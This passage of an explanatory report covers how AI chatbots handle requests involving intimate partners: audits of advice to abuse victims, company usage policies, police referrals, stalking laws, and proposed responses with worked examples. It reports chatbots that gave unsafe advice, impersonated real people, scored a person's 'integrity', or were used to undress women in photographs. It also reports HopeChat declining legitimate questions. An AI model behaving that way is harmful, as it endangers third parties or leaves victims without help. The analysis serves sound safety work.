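Still, the test is in one respect more realistic than Lyu's audit, whose prompts described abuse openly. A real abuser can leave out the incriminating details or claim to be the victim. A chatbot that refuses 97% of openly abusive requests might refuse far fewer disguised ones. Neither study measured the difference, which would require sending the same requests with and without the disguise.

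### Advice to victims

The headline of NYU Tandon's own announcement, *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors*, is closer to the paper's main findings. Experts checked 268 answers to victims' questions against guidance from domestic violence organisations and other trusted sources, and found something wrong with 86% of the answers. GPT-4o had the lowest share of unsafe answers (54%) and Aimee the highest (74%), but GPT-4o answered 139 questions and the others only 43 each, so small differences between them mean little.

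Most of the safety problems were missing warnings. In 88 cases, Prakash and colleagues noted that a chatbot should have advised the victim to gather evidence without alerting the abuser. In another 80, it should have warned that changes such as resetting a password the abuser knows could make the abuse worse.

Other advice was useless. The chatbots suggested a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, 21 times for problems it doesn't solve, including spyware already on the phone. They also recommended securing the home Wi-Fi when the abuser lived in the home. Five times they mentioned GPS jammers or apps that fake a phone's location, although jammers are illegal in the United States.

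The researchers then asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse how confident they would be in following the advice, and how difficult it would be. Most were at least somewhat confident. Aimee had the highest average confidence score, even though it gave the most unsafe answers. Participants rated the answers that experts considered faultless no higher than the rest. This suggests that victims can't easily tell good advice from bad, although only 22 of the answers they rated were faultless. Many participants did recognise the danger themselves, and comments about retaliation or escalation came up 72 times. One participant said their spouse paid the phone bill and would want to know why they needed their own plan.

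### Chatbots compared with Google and Reddit

Victims can also get bad advice from web searches or strangers on a forum. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) compared advice from chatbots, web pages and Reddit threads. They used an AI model to extract 2,797 questions from victims from a decade of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. In September 2025, they put 50 of the questions to the free versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth and HopeChat, another chatbot for victims of domestic violence. They then checked the chatbots' answers, as well as web pages and Reddit threads relevant to the same questions.

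| | Web pages | Reddit threads | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 236 | 30 | 250 |
| Correct and complete | 7.8% | 0% | 16.8% |
| Correct but incomplete | 48.1% | 63.3% | 44.8% |
| Damaging | 17.3% | 13.3% | 19.6% |

The researchers classed advice as damaging if it could increase the danger or destroy evidence, such as telling someone to reset a phone without first documenting what was on it. One such recommendation was enough to put an otherwise good answer in this category. Chatbots have the highest figure, but the differences are too small to matter much. The Reddit figure represents four threads. The researchers had also removed irrelevant pages and threads but kept every chatbot answer.

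GPT-5, Claude and Gemini gave instructions that someone could follow for 46% to 88% of questions, compared with 11% of relevant web pages and 1% of relevant Reddit threads. Clear instructions help when the advice is sound, but they also make bad advice easier to follow. For example, GPT-5, Claude and Ruth recommended unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, without discussing the risk of renewed contact.

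In response to one question about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude first suggested that feeling watched might be a sign of a mental health condition. A reply like this might have helped Jane Doe's ex-boyfriend, who believed that powerful people were watching him. But someone whose ex really has hidden a camera would hear once again that they are imagining it.

Prakash and colleagues counted missing warnings as unsafe, while Tabassum and colleagues called answers damaging only if they made harmful recommendations. The share of damaging answers is far lower than the share of unsafe ones, but because of this difference it doesn't show that chatbots improved. Tabassum and colleagues also rated whether answers considered risks such as escalation, and 44% of Ruth's did not.

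### When advice for a victim helps an abuser

Advice to victims is hard to fix without also helping abusers, because several of the facts that Prakash and colleagues wanted chatbots to include would be useful to both. A victim needs to know that some spyware can survive a factory reset, or she may trust a phone that is still being monitored, but an abuser who reads this learns that a reset might not end his access. If a chatbot explains that a partner who knows too much about someone's phone activity may be using spyware, an abuser learns to be careful about what he mentions. A list of the ways someone could be tracking a phone would also give an abuser methods to use.

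Even advice about securing one's own account can help someone act against a partner. A man who holds the account for a home camera could follow instructions meant for his wife and lock her out of the camera.

Prakash and colleagues found a similar problem with parental control apps, which can do much the same things as software for spying on a partner. App stores allow them, so chatbots often treated them as legitimate and recommended them. Whether using one is legitimate depends on who is being monitored and whether they agreed, and the chatbot usually has only the user's word for that.

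But some information helps victims much more than abusers, or the reverse. An abuser would gain little from the details of a domestic violence organisation, or from the warnings that chatbots most often left out, about gathering evidence discreetly and preparing for the abuser's reaction. Chatbots could therefore correct many of their safety failures with little risk to anyone else. Conversely, a victim seldom needs instructions for installing spyware, though she may need to know what it can do and how to look for it.

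Avoiding technical detail altogether isn't a good solution. HopeChat seemed to make fewer unsafe recommendations partly because it gave little specific advice, and more than half of its answers had no substantive technical guidance. It also declined questions about stalking and harassment that didn't explicitly mention domestic violence. A test would need to measure both help given to abusers and completeness, because chatbots that withhold advice would score well on the first alone and chatbots that answer everyone in full would score well on the second alone.

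Researchers already have material for a test of how much chatbots help both abusers and victims. Tabassum and colleagues set aside 242 questions that seemed to come from people with abusive intentions, about 8% of the questions they extracted about technology and abuse. They didn't send these to the chatbots. The 8% comes from one forum and depends on people revealing their intentions, so it isn't an estimate of how many chatbot users are abusers. Researchers could match each of the 242 questions with a similar one from a victim and have experts judge how much the answers would help each person.

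Two related projects date from June 2026. *HelpBench* assesses how well models give advice on privacy, safety and security. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* takes 475 Reddit posts about relationships, rewrites each for four different couples, and asks models whether the post describes partner violence. It has no correct answers to compare the models' judgements with, so it can show that a model judges the same story inconsistently but not which judgement is right. Its method could also help fill a gap in Lyu's audit by testing whether a label such as "my husband" weakens a model's safeguards as much as "my wife" does.

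## What company rules and laws say about the third party

Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their rules for users in autumn 2026. Both companies forbid most of the conduct in the court cases above and much of what Lyu and colleagues asked chatbots to justify. Neither has a rule about making a partner jealous, and their rules on pressuring someone are either narrow or too vague to apply to a couple's quarrel.

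### What users may not do to other people

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November. Both bind the user, who can lose access for breaking them.

| | Anthropic forbids | OpenAI forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Stalking and covert tracking | Tracking a person's location, communications, online activity or associations without consent | Harassment and intimidation; monitoring or profiling people's private information without authorization |
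| Impersonation | Impersonating real people, or inventing personas, to mislead others | Impersonation; using someone's likeness without consent in a way that could pass for real |
| Manipulation of a person | Shaming, humiliating, intimidating or harassing people | Manipulating or deceiving people; exploiting their vulnerabilities |
| Intimate images | Creating, sharing or threatening to share them without consent | Non-consensual intimate content |
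| Judgments about absent people | Scoring someone's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent | Evaluating or classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits; defamation |

Anthropic's ban on tracking extends to "analysis of previously collected data". Read literally, the ban covers a man who pastes in six months of his girlfriend's messages to ask whether she is cheating, as well as a woman who pastes in her ex's messages to work out whether he is becoming more dangerous. Anthropic makes exceptions for journalism and security research, among other things, but not for people trying to protect themselves. It presumably doesn't enforce the rule against people in her position.

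A separate Anthropic rule forbids tools that monitor a device without the authorization of "the system owner". A husband who bought his wife's phone might claim to be its owner, but the tracking rule still requires her consent if she is the person being tracked.

James Florence's chatbots, which posed as one of his victims, would break both companies' rules on impersonation. The rules are less clear on ghostwriting, where the sender has agreed to it and only the recipient is misled. Anthropic's separate rules for AI agents forbid impersonating someone without that person's consent, so they don't protect the recipient. But its main policy also forbids convincing people that they are interacting with a human when they are not. A man could probably read and send one AI-written apology within the rules, but probably couldn't have an agent text his girlfriend all evening.

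Anthropic and OpenAI differ most on manipulation. Anthropic's clauses against manipulative and deceptive techniques apply only to people who build or run a product. Someone who wants a message that will make his girlfriend feel guilty for visiting her sister isn't doing either, so to prohibit the message Anthropic would have to treat it as shaming or harassment. OpenAI's ban on manipulating or deceiving people has no such limit, and in theory it covers inventing a boyfriend, as well as harmless deception such as hiding plans for a surprise party. Its examples include cheating in education, fraud and election interference, so OpenAI probably didn't have couples in mind.

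Both companies' rules on judging people would forbid the "integrity score" that ChatGPT allegedly gave Jane Doe. OpenAI's wording resembles that of the European Union's AI Act, which bans social scoring and some kinds of crime prediction. The Act was written mainly with governments and businesses in mind, and the wording fits private life badly. Taken literally, a ban on evaluating people by their social behaviour would cover an ordinary question like "Is my boyfriend being selfish?" OpenAI also forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime based *solely* on their traits or a profile. The rule should allow a woman to ask whether her husband will hit her again, because she is relying on what he has already done, but a cautious system could miss the distinction.

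### What Anthropic tells its models

Usage policies restrict what people may do. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents on how a model should behave, and these matter more in an ordinary conversation, where no employee is reading.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude follows: Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. A user's partner is not a principal, so Claude should treat any instructions in the partner's messages as information, not as orders. Claude should still care about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests.

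That example applies fairly well to a husband who asks for help replying to his wife. Claude can help him make his case but shouldn't lie to her for him. It applies less well to a wife who is only being talked about, because Claude isn't communicating with her. She depends on the constitution's more general instruction to weigh possible harms, including how likely and severe they are and whether the person affected has consented.

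The constitution also lists protections for users that businesses building on Claude cannot switch off, such as a referral to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. It has no similar list for people outside the conversation.

Two other passages bear on dual-use requests, and the first concerns stated intent. Claude should help someone who asks how to reset the password for an online bank account, but not someone who asks how to reset the password for their grandmother's account so that they can steal her money. By the same reasoning, Claude shouldn't help a man who says he wants to get into his girlfriend's email to catch her out. The passage doesn't cover a man who leaves out the reason.

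The other passage covers that case. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm. Others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large. This method is sensible, but it requires at least a rough idea of who is asking, and there is very little information about who asks questions about a partner's phone.

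### OpenAI's Model Spec and the question of breaking up

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Spec around five values. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is minimising harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. A partner who receives a breakup text written by ChatGPT is among those affected.

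But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation" of its approach, meaning the intent of the people giving the instructions. How the model should weigh that intent against care for someone else depends on the examples. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

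OpenAI's clearest statement about couples is still the one on breakups from August 2025. If a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh the pros and cons instead of answering. OpenAI's reason was that users should make high-stakes personal decisions themselves. The boyfriend also benefits, because ChatGPT doesn't judge him after hearing only one side.

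The statement covers what the user should do next, but not questions of blame such as "Was she being unfair to me?", which most of the complaints from divorcing spouses were about. It could also be bad advice in the worst cases. If a woman says that her boyfriend choked her last night, a balanced list of pros and cons would be a poor response.

### Companion makers and xAI

Character.AI, whose users create chatbots for others to talk to, has a rule against impersonating real people. In October 2024, Drew Crecente found a chatbot on the site with the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whose ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006. The company removed it for breaking that rule, but only after the family complained, so a rule like this does little for a woman who doesn't know a chatbot of her exists.

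xAI's 2025 acceptable use policy prohibited violating a person's privacy and depicting people's likenesses in a pornographic manner. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X nevertheless got xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs on a large scale, until the company restricted the feature. Grok itself could have blocked these requests.

Disputes over Replika have mostly concerned its users. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million for processing users' data without a proper legal basis and for failing to check users' ages. The case did not focus on the people users discuss with Replika, although the conversations also contain data about them.

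### When a company goes to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can reach the police. Automated systems flag it, and trained staff then read it in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

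OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring users to the police before and after a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. It had banned the perpetrator's account in June 2025 but had not told the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company would now refer the same account. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time to be referred. She also disclosed that the perpetrator had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the perpetrator's name became public, so a ban gives a third party limited protection.

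The word "imminent" suits a case like Darren Zhou's but suits stalking much less well, since a stalker can frighten someone for months without planning an attack on any particular day. Reviewing behaviour over time should help, but only if the automated systems flag the conversations.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. OpenAI did not disclose how many involved threats against a specific person, how many involved threats against a partner or ex, or how many led to charges. It linked to news reports on two cases as evidence that referrals work. One is a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, apparently Zhou's. The other concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his young son. The farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only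 his client's messages and not ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It also plans to let ChatGPT end a chat with a user who keeps fixating on hurting another person. Ending the chat would stop ChatGPT from contributing further, but it wouldn't inform the other person.

OpenAI's April post describes alerts to the parents of teenagers and a planned "trusted contact" for adults, both meant to protect the user. It does not mention warning a third party in danger. Therapists in California, by contrast, have a duty to take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable victim, which the state's supreme court set out in *Tarasoff* in 1976. In that case, a student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman who had rejected him. Campus police detained him briefly and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed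 her.

That duty arises from the relationship between therapist and patient, so it doesn't automatically extend to a company that runs a chatbot. The company also may not know who "my ex" is, and because many violent messages are fantasies or fiction, warnings could terrify people who were never in danger. These practical objections are weaker when a user gives the person's full name and the company already considers the threat serious enough to report to the police. Doe asked the court to order warnings of this kind.

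Under its policy, Anthropic promises to report only child sexual abuse to the authorities. But Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company voluntarily reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks, one involving an alleged threat to its chief executive, and that it has published no threshold for doing so. A woman whose ex makes threats against her in conversations with Claude therefore can't know whether Anthropic would report him.

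### Where a third party can complain

A partner or ex can report harmful outputs to Anthropic by email and can report misuse to OpenAI. Anthropic's quickest reporting route is a button next to the answer, but only the person having the conversation can press it. Neither company's policy promises a third party a reply, a deadline or a decision.

OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced its rules wrongly, and Doe's ex-boyfriend did appeal. Its policy offers no matching appeal to people who complain that a user has harmed them and get no result, as Doe says happened to her.

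She could also have gone to the police and hoped they would ask OpenAI for the chats. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are very small for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so the police probably seldom ask for chats in harassment cases.

European data protection law also lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, or ask it to delete the data, whether or not they are customers. A woman whose boyfriend pastes her messages into a chatbot probably can't use this law against him, because it exempts purely personal activities, but the exemption doesn't cover the company. Few people would get much out of such a request, though, because the company would have to find them in someone else's conversations, perhaps under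 a first name or "my girlfriend", and could withhold anything if sharing it would violate the user's own rights.

### What the law forbids

Laws on stalking and harassment mostly apply to the use of AI without mentioning it, because they cover what someone does to a victim, whatever tool they use.

The European Union's Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to criminalize several kinds of online abuse by 14 June 2027. One is cyberstalking, which means repeatedly or continuously monitoring someone's movements and activities through technology, without consent or legal authority, in a way likely to cause them serious harm. Another is cyber harassment, which includes repeated threats likely to make someone seriously fear for their safety, and publishing someone's personal data to incite others to harm them. The directive also covers sharing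 real or fake intimate images without consent.

The directive's requirement of serious harm excludes some surveillance. If a husband has an assistant summarise his wife's location every evening and never tells her, a court would have to decide whether this was likely to harm her seriously even though she didn't know about it. The directive also treats an offence against a current or former partner as a possible reason for a heavier sentence. By contrast, ChatGPT and Claude were less strict about partners than about strangers in the audit by Lyu and colleagues.

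The US federal stalking law covers people who use the internet or other electronic communications to harass, intimidate or watch someone. Prosecutors must prove a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts, so a single cruel message written with ChatGPT's help would not be enough. They must also prove that the person intended, for example, to harass or intimidate the victim, and that the conduct either put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury or would reasonably be expected to cause substantial emotional distress.

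The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. This is a rare case in which a company must act on a third party's complaint by a deadline. But the deadline applies only to platforms where people post images, so it doesn't help someone whose ex has generated a fake and kept it on his phone.

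England and Wales have the broadest relevant offences. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 lists examples of stalking that include monitoring someone's use of the internet and publishing material that claims to come from them. That would cover a chatbot like Florence's, provided the conduct as a whole amounted to harassment. Since 2015 it has also been a crime to repeatedly control or coerce a partner or family member if this makes them fear violence on at least two occasions, or causes them serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life. The offence applies only if the accused knew or ought to have known that the behaviour would have that effect. Each act can be lawful on its own, so this offence fits the pressure some spouses described more closely than the others do.

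### Companion-chatbot laws protect users

New York and California passed the first American laws specifically on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025 and January 2026. New York requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to respond when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. California has similar rules and extra protections for minors. Neither state requires a company to do anything when a user talks about harming a partner.

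California's law lets any "person" injured by a violation sue, wording that isn't limited to users. A husband could try to argue that a companion app harmed him through his wife, but he would have to show that the company broke one of the law's rules, which cover how it treats her.

### Pressure that breaks no rule

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for five ways to make her boyfriend jealous at a wedding, or a man asks for a message that will make his wife feel too guilty to go away for the weekend. Both requests are legal almost everywhere. Anthropic's usage policy probably allows the first and may allow the second. OpenAI's ban on manipulating people could cover both, but nothing in the policy shows that OpenAI applies it to such requests. The same is true of 30-page messages and amateur diagnoses, at least until they amount to harassment.

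Legislators have good reasons not to outlaw making a partner jealous or guilty. Couples do this all the time, usually without lasting damage, and a law against it would be impossible to enforce fairly. Company bans have a similar problem, because systems or staff would have to look for manipulation in private conversations about people's marriages. A woman who writes a misleading text to get out of the house safely could lose her account, as could a man who wants to keep his wife at home.

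A model can respond to such requests without anyone banning the user or calling the police. It can help with part of a message, ask what the user hopes will happen, or leave out the line that is meant to hurt. The rules give it much less guidance on this than on crimes. The constitution's instructions to care about other people and weigh harms apply, and so does OpenAI's value of care. Both leave the decision to the model's judgement, in a conversation where only one partner is present.

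## How a model should respond

A model that has to use its own judgement about a quarrel between partners has options besides complying or refusing. The table lists seven possible responses, each with its main reason and its drawback.

| Response | Reason for it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Help as asked | Most requests about a partner are harmless, and adults can run their own love lives | If the request is harmful, the partner pays for it |
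| Help with the underlying aim | The aim, such as reassurance, is often fine even if the method isn't | The model may guess the aim wrongly |
| Ask a question | One fact, such as whether the partner has said to stop, can change the right answer | A dishonest user can lie, and a frightened one may give up |
| State the missing side | The partner isn't there to explain | It can sound like taking an abuser's side |
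| Decline a part | The user still gets the harmless part | The user may get the rest elsewhere |
| Refuse | The model contributes nothing to a serious wrong | A user with a good reason gets nothing |
| Have the company escalate | Staff can close an account or alert the police | Strangers read private conversations, and a mistake can lead to an arrest |

Users care a lot about how a model declines. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave 480 people an innocent or malicious reason for asking a chatbot something, then had them rate its response. Participants preferred full answers even when their assigned reason was malicious. They liked "partial compliance" best of the four kinds of refusal, and it produced less than half as many negative reactions as a flat refusal.

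But the study defined partial compliance as an answer that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, without disclosing that anything was left out. Such an answer could be dangerous for someone who asks how to find a tracker, because she may think she has checked everything. A model that declines part of a request should say so, even if users like it less. The ratings also came only from the people asking, and a partner might have preferred the flat refusal.

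### Complicity and manipulation

A model that helps someone mistreat a partner may share the blame, even though it isn't the main wrongdoer. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary, causal contribution to someone else's wrong. They grade it by factors such as how close the contribution was to the wrong, how often it happened and whether anyone can undo it. A passage from their earlier book, quoted in *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, adds that people can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, as long as they contribute voluntarily and either know they are contributing or are to blame for not knowing.

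It is debatable whether a model can be blameworthy. If it can't, the blame presumably falls on the user and perhaps the company, but the same factors still help to rank requests. General advice on apologising contributes little to stalking, whereas writing and sending a thirtieth unwanted message contributes a lot. Another factor in the book is how essential a contribution is, according to the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*. A chatbot still helps if another chatbot would write the same message, but its help is less essential.

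A model should also consider how a message would influence the partner. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation. It covers how assistants influence their own users, but the distinctions also suit messages that users send to other people. Suppose a man wants his wife to stay home this weekend. Telling her that he has missed her is persuasion, pretending to be ill is deception, and threatening to lock her out is coercion. Manipulation is harder to identify, but a message designed to make her feel like a bad mother for leaving would probably qualify. A model can help him write the first message without helping with the others.

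### Six requests about a partner

A man asks an assistant for a funnier version of a flirtatious text to a woman he met last week. The assistant has his draft and perhaps her last reply. She may not know that he had help, but his interest in her is real, and the most likely harm is that she goes on a date expecting him to be wittier than he is. The assistant should edit the message, keep it close to how he writes, and not invent interests he doesn't have.

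If a message thread shows that a woman has ignored a user's last six messages, the assistant should tell him so before drafting a seventh. *TrustMI* (2026), a paper on how assistants trust their users, points out that a user may send a drafted text immediately and unchanged, so the assistant can't see how he uses it.

**Staging a companion chat.** A woman asks for a week of messages from an AI boyfriend called Marco, to leave open on a tablet for her real boyfriend to find. She has explained the purpose, so the model doesn't have to guess. The plan depends on deceiving her boyfriend, who would be upset about a relationship that never existed. He might also pull away from her or, if he is violent, attack her.

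The model should probably decline to fake the chat and offer to help her tell him she feels ignored. This is a close call because the trick is legal and some couples would laugh about it later. If she only wanted ideas for getting his attention at a wedding, such as dancing with her friends, the model should help without comment.

**Judging a partner from pasted messages.** A man pastes in his girlfriend's texts and asks whether she is cheating. The model has only the messages he selected and his account of them. She probably hasn't agreed to this, and a wrong answer could cost her the relationship. A good reply would separate what the messages show from what he suspects, and wouldn't give her a score. For example:

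> I can't tell from these messages whether she's cheating. She cancelled dinner twice this month and mentioned Tom from work four times, which could mean an affair or could mean a deadline and a new colleague. I've also seen only what you copied, and I can't ask her what she meant. You could ask her, "You've cancelled twice and I miss you. Is something going on?"

The model shouldn't stay neutral if the messages contain threats or demand that he account for every hour of his day. It should call them threatening or controlling, because the words themselves are evidence. It still can't diagnose her with a personality disorder.

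**Arguing aloud.** Someone puts an assistant on speakerphone during a fight and asks it to explain why their partner is wrong, as the driver in the Futurism recording did. The model may hear a second voice without being able to tell who is speaking. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard chat formats have a single "user" role, and cites research in which assistants mistook a nearby speaker for the user. The partner may not have agreed to involve the assistant and may be unable to leave, and children may be listening.

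The assistant should keep its answer short and not give a verdict. It could say, "It sounds as if someone else is there. I can help if you both want that, but I won't take sides." If the other person says no, it should stop. If one of them sounds frightened or is threatening the other, the assistant should suggest getting to a safe place and calling for help instead of offering to mediate.

**Reading messages secretly.** A woman asks how to read her husband's texts without his knowing. Her wording tells the model that he hasn't agreed, though not why she wants to do it. Secret access would expose his friends' messages as well as his own. The model should refuse to explain how to get in, but it can help with either of the likeliest reasons for asking:

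> I won't help you get into his phone secretly. If you think he's having an affair, I can help you work out what to ask him and what to do if you don't believe the answer. If you're afraid of him, opening his phone could put you in more danger if he notices. A domestic violence service can help you plan for your safety and keep a secure record of any threats he's sent you. If he might check this device, it's safer to contact them from one he can't access.

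She doesn't have to prove that she is a victim to get this advice. A controlling wife would get it too, but the advice wouldn't help her read her husband's messages.

**Impersonating a partner.** A man asks a model to write to his ex-girlfriend's employer in her name, or to run a chatbot that talks to strangers as her. The request names a real person, and nothing suggests she agreed. The messages would deceive everyone who received them. She could lose her job, or strangers could be told where to find her, as happened to one of James Florence's victims. The man may be unable to undo the damage. The model should refuse briefly and not offer a milder version.

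Pretending to be a partner isn't always deceptive, though. If a woman wants to practise telling her boyfriend that she is moving out, the model can play him in a private rehearsal. It should remind her, especially if she is afraid of him, that the real boyfriend may react differently.

### Two questions about phones, with invented numbers

The following example takes two questions about phones and considers everyone who might ask them, as Askell and colleagues recommend. All the numbers are invented, and none of the studies above measured the real ones.

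Suppose 1,000 people ask how to secretly read a partner's messages. Of these, 100 are afraid of their partner and want to know what he is planning, and the other 900 are jealous, curious or controlling. Another 1,000 people ask how to find a tracker on their own phone. In this group, 300 are being tracked, 650 wrongly fear they are, and the other 50 have put a tracker on a partner's phone and want to know how she might find it.

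Full help means answering the question in detail and adding safety advice. Partial help means giving the safety advice and telling the user that the technical steps are being left out. Some people who don't get an answer from the model find one elsewhere.

| Invented outcomes | Full help | Partial help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *1,000 people ask how to read a partner's messages* | | | |
| Frightened users who get useful help | 80 | 70 | 20 |
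| Partners of the other users whose messages are read | 500 | 150 | 150 |
| *1,000 people ask how to find a tracker* | | | |
| Tracked users who find the tracker | 240 | 120 | 60 |
| Partners whose abuser hides a tracker better | 20 | 10 | 5 |

For the first question, partial help is best. Compared with partial help, full help would benefit 10 more frightened users but expose 350 more partners. If even a tenth of those partners were living with someone controlling, full help would put 35 people at greater risk. Refusal would protect no more partners than partial help does, and 50 fewer frightened users would get useful help.

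For the second question, full help is best. Compared with refusal, it lets 180 more people find a tracker and lets abusers hide 15 more trackers. At these rates, abusers would have to outnumber tracked users two to one before full help harmed as many people as it helped. The 650 users who aren't being tracked would also gain some peace of mind. But full help has to include a warning that removing a tracker may alert the abuser. Prakash and colleagues found that chatbots often omit such warnings.

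The two answers differ mainly because the first kind of help gives access to someone else's phone, while the second lets people check their own. The first answer also depends on safety advice being nearly as useful to frightened people as secret access would be. If partial help benefited only 20 of the 100, the choice would be harder, because full help would benefit 60 more while doing the same harm to 350 partners.

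### When the harm becomes clear late

A man spends an evening getting an assistant to improve an apology to his ex-girlfriend. After the third draft he writes, "She's blocked me, so I'll send it from my sister's account." By then he has a good apology and can send it without more help.

The assistant should stop editing and explain why. It could say that it wrote the drafts believing she was willing to hear from him, that blocking him means she isn't, and that he shouldn't send the message from any account. It can then offer to help him get through the evening without contacting her. An AI agent that can send messages should also cancel any it has scheduled to her and tell him. It shouldn't write to her itself, even to apologise, because she has asked for no contact.

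By Lepora and Goodin's standard, the assistant isn't complicit in writing the first three drafts if nothing suggested that she wanted to be left alone. If he had mentioned at the start that she had asked for space, the assistant's ignorance would be harder to excuse. If it wrote a fourth draft, it would be helping knowingly. But an assistant can also overreact. If someone says "I could kill him" after finding a sink full of dishes, the assistant needn't treat every earlier question as part of a plan to harm him.

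Sometimes the warning sign is in another conversation. A man might write on Monday that his wife wants to leave and that he will never let her, then ask on Thursday, in a new chat, how to turn on location sharing for a phone on the family plan. A model without access to Monday's chat would probably assume he is a parent.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, safe responses to possible harm to others improved by 52% when the risk emerged over several conversations and by 16% when it emerged within a single long conversation. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. If these are relative improvements, 52% could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or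 from 50% to 76%.

OpenAI has since announced that when recent chats contain signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious about sharing information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Both measures are meant for acute danger, so they may not catch a man who never mentions violence but slowly collects his wife's passwords, timetable and bank alerts.

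Giving a model more memory also has risks for victims. OpenAI's summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. If a woman once vented about her violent husband, ChatGPT could respond warily when she later needs help. Even an accurate summary can present one person's account as established fact, so a note that a user "has an abusive ex" should attribute that claim to the user.

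An abuser may also have access to the account. Chen and colleagues cite research in which a shared voice assistant revealed sensitive information from one person to the next person who used it. If a woman has asked about shelters, the assistant shouldn't mention it when someone opens a new chat on the family tablet. Notes about a user's safety should therefore influence a reply without appearing in it, though this makes it harder for users to notice and correct a false note.

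### Loyalty to the user

Some people think an assistant should simply take its user's side, as a lawyer would. *AI loyalty* (2020) argues for loyal assistants and discusses an objection from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who worries that such an assistant could obey the law and still violate social norms for its user's benefit. The paper replies that an advanced loyal assistant would consider other people because its user would, and that it could prompt the user to reflect before doing something that seems wrong.

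That works for a woman who is about to send something cruel that she would regret in the morning, but it doesn't help the partner of a user who has thought it over and still wants to hurt them. Protecting that partner requires a limit that doesn't depend on what the user cares about.

Human agents face limits on what they can do for the people they work for. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that agency law covers the agent, the person the agent works for and the third party. If the law always favoured the employer, third parties could never rely on agents, and employers could more easily push costs onto others. The argument is mostly about contracts, but something similar applies to couples. If assistants will tell any lie for their users, people have less reason to trust a partner's AI-assisted apology, even when the partner is honest.

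### Autonomy and moralising

OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society. This is a good reason for a model not to refuse requests merely because they are petty or unwise. Adults are entitled to flirt badly, sulk, or go back to someone their friends dislike, and a model that tried to stop them would be overbearing.

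The partner is also an adult, and a man who secretly reads his girlfriend's messages takes away her choice about what to tell him. His autonomy therefore isn't enough to decide whether a model should help. Autonomy is a stronger reason to help when a request mainly affects the user, or when the partner can see a provocation and respond to it.

A model can protect a partner without preaching, usually by stating its limit in one sentence and spending the rest of the reply on something useful. A user who asks for a funnier text doesn't need a paragraph on consent. Zheng and colleagues found that people's reasons for asking, innocent or malicious, barely affected how they rated responses, so annoyance at a refusal isn't evidence of bad intentions.

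### One-sided evidence and wrongful refusals

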